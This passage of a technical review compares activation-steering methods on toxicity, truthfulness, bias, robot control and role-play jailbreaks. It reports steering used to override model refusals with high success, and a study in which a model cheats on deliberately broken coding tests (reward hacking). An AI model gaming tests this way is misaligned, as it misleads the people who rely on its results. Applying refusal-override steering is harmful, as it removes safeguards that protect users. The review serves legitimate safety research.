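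A larger shift might have matched MiMiC's effect, but the comparison includes only one strength for each edit. That larger shift might also have damaged the output more than MiMiC did, since damage tends to grow faster than strength. Neither edit matched the best specialized methods, such as DExperts, which relies on additional fine-tuned models and reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2.

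Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they fitted the edits to the activation at the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation. An edit that matches the distribution of activations at the ends of sentences may not match the distribution in the middle.

Covariance matching had a clearer advantage in a test that involved no text generation. Singh and colleagues took activations from short biographies, moved those of men toward those of women, and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from the results. For each profession, they measured how much the classifier's rate of correct predictions differed by gender. With Llama 2 7B, the typical gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 with mean matching and 0.085 with MiMiC, while accuracy stayed between 78 and 80 percent. MiMiC also had the smallest gap with BERT and GPT-2.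 But in a similar test on dialect and sentiment, the two edits reduced bias by about the same amount.

These bias results show that covariance can carry information about gender that a shift does not remove. But the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited activations, whereas steering passes them to later layers that were trained on unedited activations. Keeping an existing model fluent is a different task from removing information that a new classifier could use.

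### Matching one coordinate at a time

Matching the full covariance requires a lot of data. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the covariance at one layer has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but steering datasets often contain only a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions before editing them in the biography test.

Rodríguez and colleagues, a group at Apple, avoid the problem by treating each coordinate separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts a coordinate's source values and target values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line through the pairs. If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 3, 5 and 7, the line is x′ = 2x + 1, the same map as in the earlier example. With a and b as the sorted source and target values, and bars for their means,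 the line has

slope ω = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / Σ(a − ā)²

intercept β = b̄ − ωā

The paper's printed formula has the target values in the denominator, apparently by mistake. It would give a slope of ½ here, halving the spread instead of doubling it.

Linear-AcT can match the mean and approximately match the spread of every coordinate, but it can't change the correlations between coordinates. It also fits each coordinate's linear map to activations averaged over a sentence's tokens. Individual tokens' activations vary more than these averages do, so the spreads it matches aren't quite those of the activations it edits.

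Editing one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so each map has to account for the ones before it. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer's map, run the examples through the model again with that map in place, and then fit the second layer's map. When suppressing a behavior, they leave a value unchanged if it falls outside the range seen in the source examples, where the fitted map is least reliable. Each map is a multiplication and an addition, so a developer can merge it into the model's existing linear layers without slowing generation.

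A strength λ between 0 and 1 blends the original value with the mapped one:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λ(ωx + β)

They also tested Mean-AcT, which fixes ω at 1 and so only shifts each coordinate. Its blended formula simplifies to x + λ(b̄ − ā), which is ordinary mean-difference addition. Mean-AcT uses the same sequential fitting procedure as Linear-AcT and differs mainly in not rescaling the activations, so it is a much closer control than additive methods from other papers.

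#### Toxicity

The main test used 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. For each method with an adjustable strength, Rodríguez and colleagues reported the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. The additive baselines included ActAdd, which uses the difference between one pair of prompts, and ITI-C, a version of Inference-Time Intervention that takes its direction from a linear classifier.

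| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Perplexity of generated text | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| | ActAdd | 3.96 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| | ITI-C | 0.74 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
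| | ActAdd | 5.57 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| | ITI-C | 1.60 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama, with little change in perplexity or MMLU accuracy. Mean-AcT, a plain shift, cut it by factors of 7.7 and 4.2. Because the two methods reduced toxicity by almost the same amount, we can compare their side effects directly. In Gemma, Mean-AcT had slightly smaller side effects on all three measures, and it raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.23, compared with 0.81 for Linear-AcT. In Llama, the side effects were nearly identical. A second toxicity measure, with a language model as the judge, gave the two methods about equal scores in Gemma and Mean-AcT slightly better ones in Llama.

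Rescaling therefore brought no visible benefit here, even though Rodríguez and colleagues show that toxic and non-toxic activations have different spreads in Gemma2-2B. Either the differences were too small to matter, or activations with the wrong spread did not noticeably damage the model's output.

#### Truthfulness and concepts

Linear-AcT did slightly better than Mean-AcT on TruthfulQA. On the version with one correct answer, accuracy in Gemma rose from 21.1 percent to 25.1 with Mean-AcT and 26.0 with Linear-AcT. In Llama, it rose from 25.5 percent to 32.9 and 33.2. The larger lead, in Gemma, is about eight questions out of 817. MMLU accuracy was 0.3 points lower with Linear-AcT than with Mean-AcT in Gemma and about the same in Llama.

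Linear-AcT's clearest advantage was that its strength was easier to set. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B toward writing about seven everyday concepts, using 700 sentences that contained each concept and 700 that didn't. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as transport theory predicts. At that strength, 87 percent of the generated sentences contained the concept, and their perplexity was 8.5. At higher strengths, perplexity rose quickly and the concept became less common. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5. ITI-C matched Linear-AcT on concept presence and perplexity, but it needed a strength of about 5, which wasn't its best setting for reducing toxicity.

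*Angular Steering* claims a similar advantage for rotation. A developer who uses Linear-AcT can start at a strength of 1 and may not need to search further, though tuning an additive method can apparently give a similar result, at least on these concepts.

### Learning the maps jointly and weighting the examples

Fitting one layer at a time does not account for each map's effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which keeps the scale and shift for each coordinate but trains the maps for all layers together. It sorts the steered source values and the target values, sums the squared gaps between them across every coordinate and layer, and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

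Using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations in Gemma2-2B from 4.00 to 0.73 percent. Wikipedia perplexity rose from 14.8 to 15.5, and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.0 to 52.2 percent. Linear-AcT reduced toxicity to 1.60 percent and ITI-C to 1.17 percent. ITI-C also had lower perplexity and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than the two transport methods, LinEAS and Linear-AcT. In the other three models, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity more than ITI-C did.

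The comparison with CAA is less informative because Rodríguez and colleagues tested CAA only at a strength of 1. Applying it to every layer of Gemma cut toxicity to 0.80 percent but reduced MMLU accuracy to 27 percent, about what guessing would give. Applying it to the middle layer alone didn't reduce toxicity at all. The first setting was far too strong and the second too weak, so neither represents CAA at its best.

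LinEAS can also learn to leave most coordinates unchanged. In Qwen 7B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that editing about 1 percent of them reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, with better perplexity and MMLU scores. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a safe edit must match the whole target distribution.

Linear-AcT and LinEAS give equal weight to every sentence labeled toxic, though some express toxicity much more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the clearest examples more weight in defining the distribution. It identifies them with influence functions, which estimate how much training on a given example would strengthen a concept in the model.

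In Gemma-2-2B, weighted LinEAS cut the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic to 1.8 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the unweighted version and 34.4 percent without steering. MMLU accuracy was 52.0 percent with both versions, and Wikipedia perplexity rose from 32.4 to 34.6 with the weighting. Adding weights to Linear-AcT did much more damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the toxic share from 25.7 to 17.7 percent and MMLU accuracy from 51.7 to 27.6 percent. Dixon and colleagues leave comparisons at equal perplexity or capability to future work.

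Their results also show that Linear-AcT can do substantial damage without the weights, even at a strength of 1, which may be a natural setting for transport. When they used it at that strength on all layers of Gemma-2-2B to induce everyday concepts, the concept appeared in 71 percent of the outputs, but average MMLU accuracy fell from 55 to 47 percent and Wikipedia perplexity rose from 32 to 91. The perplexity of the generated text rose only from 6.6 to 11.2, so measuring that alone would have missed much of the damage.

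### Moving clusters separately

A single mean and spread can also describe a distribution poorly. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations for harmful requests form several groups. In Gemma2-9B, one group contained requests for harmful software, another contained requests to incite or persuade people, and a third dealt with direct crime and self-harm. A single steering vector averages over these groups and may suit none of them well.

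Their method, CHaRS, finds clusters in the source and target activations separately, using a standard algorithm called k-means. It then solves a small transport problem to decide how much of each source cluster should go to each target cluster, with nearby clusters preferred. If a_i is the center of a source cluster, b_j is the center of a target cluster and P_ij is the amount assigned from one to the other, CHaRS adds α times the vector

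v(h) = Σ P_ij k(h, a_i)(b_j − a_i) / Σ P_ij k(h, a_i)

The function k is larger when h is closer to a_i, so clusters near the activation count for more.

Suppose a coordinate has two equally large source clusters, centered at 0 and 10, and two target clusters, centered at 2 and 15. Mean-difference addition adds 3.5 to every activation. The pairing that moves activations least sends 0 to 2 and 10 to 15, with shifts of 2 and 5. CHaRS blends these two shifts. With the usual rule for setting the width of k from the median distance to the cluster centers, it adds about 2.8 to an activation at 0 and about 4.2 to one at 10. The shift therefore depends on the input, but in both cases it falls between the uniform 3.5 and the shift that cluster needs.

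Although CHaRS comes from transport theory, it doesn't match spread or covariance within clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, so each cluster's map is just a shift. With one cluster on each side, CHaRS is exactly mean-difference addition. The researchers also tried giving every cluster its own spread in each coordinate and found no improvement, possibly because they had too few examples to estimate the spreads well.

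#### Comparison with Linear-AcT

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS layer by layer, as Linear-AcT does, and compared the two in three models.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93 | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| | CHaRS | 0.53 | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80 | 9.17 | 65.5 |
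| | Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| | CHaRS | 1.23 | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43 | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| | CHaRS | 1.03 | 10.61 | 73.4 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT in every model, with the largest gain in Qwen, where it produced 43 percent fewer toxic continuations. Abdullaev and colleagues report no loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but in their results CHaRS had slightly higher Wikipedia perplexity and slightly lower MMLU accuracy in all three models. The table also doesn't include a plain shift fitted in the same way, which would have been the most useful comparison given how well Mean-AcT had done.

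#### Comparison with mean-difference addition

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with mean-difference addition at overriding refusals in seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. CHaRS had a higher success rate in every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points. In Gemma2-9B, for example, it succeeded 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for mean-difference addition. Average accuracy on tinyBenchmarks differed by less than one point between the two methods in every model. Both methods lowered accuracy considerably, from 71 percent to about 52 percent in Gemma2-9B.

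This looks like a better target effect with the same damage to the output, but the gains are small for a test of 104 prompts, where 7 points is about seven prompts. CHaRS also had an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues tried up to 15 clusters and found no clear relationship between that number and success, and the scores they reported match the best ones in that sweep. Choosing the best of many noisy results makes a method look better than it is, and mean-difference addition had no equivalent setting.

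CHaRS's success rate can depend heavily on how it pairs clusters. With five clusters in Qwen2.5-7B, transport pairing succeeded on 95 percent of prompts, pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbor on 77 percent, and spreading every source cluster evenly across the target clusters on 42 percent. Plain mean-difference addition succeeded on 91 percent, so poorly matched clusters did much worse than no clusters. But nearest-neighbor pairing reached 94 percent, only one prompt behind transport, when the researchers tuned its number of clusters separately.

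### Robot control

The strongest claim that linear steering falls short comes from robotics. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Each model combines a vision-language model that interprets the scene with an "action expert" that turns random noise into movements over ten steps. The researchers wanted to change how the robot did a task, such as how fast its arm moved, without making it fail.

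DiMaS collects activations from the action expert and sorts them by the speed of the movement they produced. The slowest and fastest quarters become the two distributions, and a transport algorithm computes a plan for pairing their samples. During a task, a linear classifier checks whether an activation already has the desired speed. If it doesn't, DiMaS finds the most similar stored source activation and moves the current activation partway to where the plan sends the stored one.

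In simulated tasks, DiMaS changed the robot arm's speed in the intended direction in both SmolVLA and π0.5. Adding a mean-difference vector or a vector from a regression, or telling the robot to work quickly or slowly, had inconsistent effects, and attempts to speed the arm up and slow it down sometimes changed its speed in the same direction. On longer tasks, slowing the arm with DiMaS reduced the success rate from 96 to 90 percent. Changing how far the arm moved vertically caused more failures, partly because an arm that stays too low can't lift an object into a basket.

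Khayatan and colleagues think linear steering fails because a direction that can be used to detect a property may not control it. In later steps of SmolVLA's action expert, a linear classifier could distinguish fast from slow activations almost perfectly. But when they moved the fast activations along the classifier's direction, the result didn't line up with the slow ones in a two-dimensional plot, because the two groups had different shapes. Moving the fast activations by the difference of means instead would at least have aligned the centers of the two groups.

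The methods in the main comparison also differed in where they edited the model. DiMaS edited one late layer of the action expert, whereas the mean-difference baseline edited every layer of the vision-language model, where fast and slow activations were harder to separate. The regression baseline was the only linear method the researchers tried in the action expert. DiMaS may have worked better partly because it edited a better place. Adding a mean-difference vector at the same layer would have tested this.

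Khayatan and colleagues found that moving activations all the way to the target distribution caused more task failures than stopping partway. They attribute this to moving too far from the original activation, so they moved activations only halfway. This result is a further difficulty for the distribution-matching argument. If landing on the target distribution is what protects a model, moving activations all the way should be safer.

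## The case for capping activations

Mean-difference addition edits even the activations that need no correction. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the model is already behaving well, adding the vector can only leave the answer as it is or make it worse. Capping edits only the activations that pass a set limit, so in principle it should leave most ordinary answers unchanged.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for a version of capping that its research fellows helped develop, warning that constantly pushing a model toward good behavior risks hurting its capabilities. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, add that every edit could cause a side effect, so editing fewer tokens gives a long response fewer chances to go wrong. Constant pushes may also compound, because a model reads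 its own steered output as it continues. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) points out that addition applies the same push no matter how far earlier pushes have already moved the activations.

### The Assistant Axis

The best-known use of capping is to keep a chat model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under each of its five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), for 1,200 responses per character. Another language model judged how fully each response adopted the role.

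The researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each character. They did the same for responses in which the model behaved normally, and then computed

v = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played characters)

This is an ordinary mean difference, computed separately for each layer. It closely matches the main direction along which the character vectors differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

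In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks mostly kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. Models that had moved further away after one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next (correlation magnitudes of 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, so a limit on distance restricts both, even though the demon gave harmful answers more often.

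### Setting the limit

Lu and colleagues call their edit activation capping, although on this axis it sets a floor:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest component along v that the edit allows. With τ = 5, a component of 7 stays at 7, and a component of 2 rises to 5. Constant addition with a strength of 3 would raise them to 10 and 5.

When capping edits an activation, it adds a multiple of the same vector that constant addition would use and, like constant addition, doesn't preserve the activation's length. Any advantage over addition along the same axis must therefore come from which activations capping edits and how far it moves each one. Capping resembles the gate in Spherical Steering in this respect.

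To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the components of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capabilities. They note that the 25th percentile is also roughly the average for the Assistant's own responses. This is puzzling because the Assistant sits near the top of the axis, so its average should rank higher among responses that include so much role-play. It would make sense if they counted percentiles down from the Assistant end.

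A floor near the Assistant's average makes capping less selective than the argument for it implies. If the Assistant's components are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the floor during normal behavior. Capping would raise these components, though many of the changes would be small. Lu and colleagues report benchmark scores for the capped models but not the share of tokens that capping changed.

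They also had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. In Qwen 3 32B they tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers, centered at different depths, and settled on layers 46 to 53 out of 64. In Llama 3.3 70B they tried blocks of 8, 16 and 24 layers and settled on layers 56 to 71 out of 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma 2 27B, the third model.

### Harmful responses and capabilities

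The main safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that capping reduced harmful responses from 83 to 41 percent in Qwen and from 65 to 33 percent in Llama. Both are reductions of about half, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly 50 percent, but the paper's text gives nearly 60 percent. Capped models still gave harmful answers far more often than unsteered models that were asked the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak, which did so at most 4.5 percent of the time.

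Lu and colleagues measured capabilities on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems | Reported change with capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | No meaningful loss in either model |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 | No meaningful loss in either model |
| GSM8k | Grade-school math | 1,000 | Qwen rose from 81 to 83 percent; no meaningful loss in Llama |
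| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 | Llama rose from 83.1 to 84.1; no meaningful loss in Qwen |

The gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. In a related experiment, the researchers found that switching the software library that ran the models alone lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent. They also chose the threshold and layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used for the final results, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it would on new tests.

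The four benchmarks probably miss some of the most likely side effects of capping. Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping could make a model worse at fiction or harmless role-play. None of the benchmarks tests either directly. Raj found hidden losses of this kind with constant addition.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several troubling conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, unsteered Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening an AI mind, while the capped model hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, unsteered Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples suggest that capping can help outside deliberate jailbreaks,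 though there are too few to estimate how often.

### The missing comparison with addition

*The Assistant Axis* does not compare capping with constant addition at settings where they have equal effects. Lu and colleagues found that adding the axis as a constant vector significantly reduced harmful responses to the same kind of jailbreak. But they added it at one middle layer and capped at a block of later layers, and they ran the capability benchmarks only with capping. Anthropic describes the two edits as similarly effective against jailbreaks, but without capability scores for addition, we can't tell whether capping preserved capabilities better.

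Comparing capping and constant addition at matched effect looks feasible, because addition can also have a large effect on this axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used addition on Qwen 3 32B with a different role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Harmful assistance fell from 51.1 to 22.9 percent, a slightly larger proportional drop than with capping in Lu and colleagues' tests. The prompts and grading differed, so this doesn't show that addition is stronger, and Yoo and colleagues didn't measure its effect on capabilities.

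However, restoring the component along the axis may not restore the behavior. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied the same Qwen model after its persona had drifted in long coding sessions. Adding the axis at layer 32 moved the activations back toward the Assistant, but a judge's score of the model's behavior didn't recover. Capping acts on the same component, though at several later layers, so it could have the same problem.

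### Tests by other groups

Meek and colleagues compared capping and addition more directly, on reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. They gave the model coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They also gave it the original tasks to check whether it could still solve real problems.

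They had good reason to expect capping to work, because the component along their hacking direction was particularly volatile shortly before the model cheated. A limit might remove the spikes without changing the rest of the reasoning. The hacking direction was a mean difference, and they limited the component along it with a ceiling, whereas Lu and colleagues used a floor. They also trained one vector to discourage cheating when used with a ceiling and another to discourage it when added. Finally, they used a floor for a direction that pointed toward reasoning that cited written rules against cheating.

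| Direction | Edit | Cheated (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Hacking | Ceiling at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Hacking | Addition of −2 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Trained vectors | Ceiling at −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Trained vectors | Addition of 12 | 0 | 88 | 77 |
| Citing the rules | Floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Citing the rules | Addition of 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |

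Along the hacking direction, capping and addition reduced cheating equally, so we can compare their side effects. The model solved 5 percentage points more of the original tasks with capping, but that is a difference of only three runs out of 60 per setting. It made more honest submissions with addition. With the trained vectors, addition did better on both measures, but the two methods used different vectors in that comparison.

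The floor result is the most relevant to the Assistant Axis, which uses the same operation. The floor left more cheating than addition did, at almost the same solve rate. It also had a lower rate of honest submissions, the only difference between paired edits in the table for which the 90 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The comparison isn't fully matched, because a higher floor might have reduced cheating further, but it provides no evidence that a floor damages output less than addition does.

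Meek and colleagues also tested 309 prompts that weren't about coding, and counted degenerate answers. With the rule-citing direction added at a strength of 24, the model cheated in 27 percent of answers and gave degenerate ones in 3 percent, compared with 30 and 7 percent for a floor at 40. They report that capping disturbed activations less than uniform addition, but without a clear gain in capability. They conclude that addition has similar effects and is the simplest method.

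Clamping, a related edit, sets the component to the same value for every token, whether it started above or below that value. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines it this way, though some papers also use the word for capping. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) compared clamping with subtracting a constant in models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning. Further training had made the models' quick answers more like their reasoned ones, and the researchers tried to undo this shift along a mean-difference direction.

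Across 15 trained versions of three models, subtraction lowered the density of words typical of reasoning from 7.22 to 4.77 per thousand tokens, while clamping lowered it only to 5.84. Yet clamping caused more repetitive loops, which appeared in 24.5 percent of outputs, compared with 21.7 percent for subtraction and 14.7 percent without steering. Liu and Honavar suspect that holding every token at one value removes variation needed for coherent output.

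This doesn't count directly against capping, which leaves tokens on the acceptable side of the limit free to vary. But if nearly every token starts below the floor, capping raises nearly all of them to the same value and in practice acts as a clamp. Capping stays selective only if the threshold suits the text the model is handling.

### English thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues set their thresholds using English responses. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues tested whether those thresholds suit other languages. They translated a sample of 30 roles and 50 questions into 30 languages, then measured where Qwen 3 32B's average activation lay during normal behavior in each language. They used the published English axis settings for capping, at layers 46 to 53.

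Only English had an average activation above the English floor. In the other 30 languages, capping would therefore raise the model's typical activation even when it was behaving normally. Averages were generally further below the floor for languages with less text on the web. Chinese came closest to English but was still below the floor, even though a Chinese company developed the model.

The direction changes across languages too. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each language. At layer 32, cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent English versions had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili versions 0.886, so noise explains only part of the gap between English and Swahili. At a similarity of 0.378, a push of length 10 along the English axis moves an activation only 3.8 along the Swahili axis, and most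 of the push goes in other directions.

The evidence that capping does little damage therefore doesn't extend to other languages. It came from English benchmarks, where the average activation needed no edit. In Swahili, the same setting would make larger and more frequent edits along a less relevant direction. Yoo and colleagues measured activations but didn't run capped models on benchmarks in these languages, so the damage could still be small. They also relied on machine translation that no person had checked.

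Setting a separate threshold for each language, as they suggest, might fix much of the problem. Also replacing the English axis with each language's own may matter less. When they used constant addition to push models toward the Assistant, each language's own axis reduced harmful answers only slightly more than the English axis did. The difference was statistically significant at just one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

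## The case for simple baselines

Most of the evidence for rotation, transport and capping comes from the groups that proposed them. Researchers who run many methods on the same tests tend to find smaller advantages. New edits seldom beat mean-difference addition by much unless they involve training, and a plain instruction in the prompt often beats both.

### Prompting in AxBench

The usual starting point for this argument is AxBench (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts. The task is to make a model bring up a concept while it answers unrelated requests, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. A judge model gives each answer the same three ratings that Louapre used for the Eiffel Tower, and the overall score is again their harmonic mean:

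overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1 for concept and 2 for everything else scores 1.5, as does one rated 1 for relevance and 2 for concept and fluency. A faint mention of the concept in a good answer therefore scores the same as a strong mention in an answer that barely addresses the request.

Prompting ranked first, and *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reports that methods that edit activations still trailed simple prompts in July 2025, although newer ones had narrowed the gap. Mean-difference addition averaged only 0.24 out of 2, but it scored higher than sparse autoencoder features (0.17) and the weights of a linear classifier (0.10). AxBench included no rotation or transport method, so it mostly compares ways of choosing a direction rather than ways of moving activations along it.

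Steering vectors use less memory and computation than prompts, an advantage their supporters often cite, but the saving is too small to justify much damage to the output. Wu calculates that in a typical 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token context, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5 percent of the memory used for the context and adds 0.06 percent to the computation. Prompting is weaker, however, when the aim is to suppress a concept.

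As in AxBench, prompts did best in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which steered models to compare things either by size or by kind. Prompt-based methods were the most accurate and agreed best with people's judgments.

A plausible reason that prompts do little damage is that they change a model's activations only through the model's own computation, so later layers receive the sort of activations they normally handle. Distribution matching is meant to achieve the same result by editing the activations directly.

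All these rankings depend on the judge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of AxBench's judge against five people, who each rated 30 outputs from six methods. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was strong. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces random errors in the ratings, but not a consistent bias toward the kind of text that one method produces.

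### Why use the mean difference?

Mean-difference addition also has some theory behind it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked which constant vector v best turns activations without a behavior into their counterparts with it. They measured the error as

L(v) = average of |h₊ − h₋ − v|²

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for a pair of examples with and without the behavior. The vector that minimizes this error is the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the mean difference. If three pairs differ by 1, 2 and 6 along one coordinate, the mean difference is 3 and the squared errors add up to 14. A shift of 2 would leave a total of 17.

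The proof covers only constant shifts. An affine map can have a smaller error, since a constant shift is one kind of affine map. A small error in the activations also doesn't guarantee fluent text.

Im and Li then compared the mean difference with three other directions in Llama 2 7B Chat. Two were principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and the third came from a classifier, as in Inference-Time Intervention. They edited the same layer each time and tuned the strength of each vector separately. The mean difference did best on multiple-choice questions about all seven behaviors tested. It gave the target answer an average probability of 71 percent, versus 56 percent for the classifier direction and 53 percent for each principal component. Principal components can fail badly because the activations may vary most along something unrelated to the behavior.

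The result was less clear for written answers. GPT-4 rated how well each answer matched the behavior on a scale of 1 to 10, and Im and Li measured the effect as the difference in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviors and the classifier direction on three. Averaged over all seven, the classifier direction had the larger effect, 1.65 points against 1.09, mostly because of one behavior. Im and Li used a strength of 1 for every vector, but the vectors had different lengths, so the comparison partly reflects length. Neither test measured fluency.

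Adding the mean difference also did harm on questions where the unsteered model already favored the target answer. It lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behavior, while the classifier direction raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference still did better overall because it helped much more on the other questions. This result is good evidence for the idea behind capping and gates, that an edit should leave some activations unchanged, even though the paper favors the mean difference.

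### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

A method can also do badly in a benchmark because of how the benchmark uses it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this happened to sparse autoencoders in AxBench. AxBench labeled each feature with a language model's guess about what it represents, and used the same steering strength for every feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen took feature labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. After removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a strength for each from 20 values. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums scored about the same as AxBench reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

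Prompting still scored higher, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler Stack Exchange labels, and LoRA might have improved too. They also selected features that were easy to label and likely to steer well, so a developer who needs a particular concept may not find such a feature for it.

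When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the original labels, they got scores about as low as AxBench's. The benchmark's result therefore seems sound for its own setup, but better labels and tuning can make a large difference. The type of edit may also have mattered, because Jørgensen and Hansen used clamping. Louapre found that clamping sparse autoencoder features introduced the concept better than adding them, without hurting fluency, while AxBench's results for Gemma favored adding.

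Jørgensen and Hansen also doubted the judge. They found several answers that were clearly about the target concept, or something close to it, but got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students gave some higher ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored any method. They don't recommend their own method for most practical uses, and call it "an exercise in controlled damage". They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. That possible unfairness matters for judging how well researchers understand activations, but a developer choosing between methods has no reason to ignore prompting's advantage.

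### An affine edit in SteeringSafety

The broad tests discussed so far left out affine edits. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) included one, affine concept editing (ACE), and compared it with two other methods that use a mean-difference direction. CAA adds the vector, while directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction. The paper calls directional ablation DIM, although it isn't mean-difference addition.

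ACE removes the component along the direction, as ablation does, then adds back a constant amount. If the constant is 5, components of 7 and 2 both become 5. ACE is closer to clamping than to affine matching because it removes the spread along the direction instead of matching it to a target.

Siu and colleagues steered three models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then measured entanglement, which is how much scores changed on datasets for other behaviors, such as sycophancy and moral judgment. The table shows the improvement on the target behavior divided by entanglement, so higher is better. A negative number means steering made the target behavior worse.

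| Target | Model | ACE | Ablation | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
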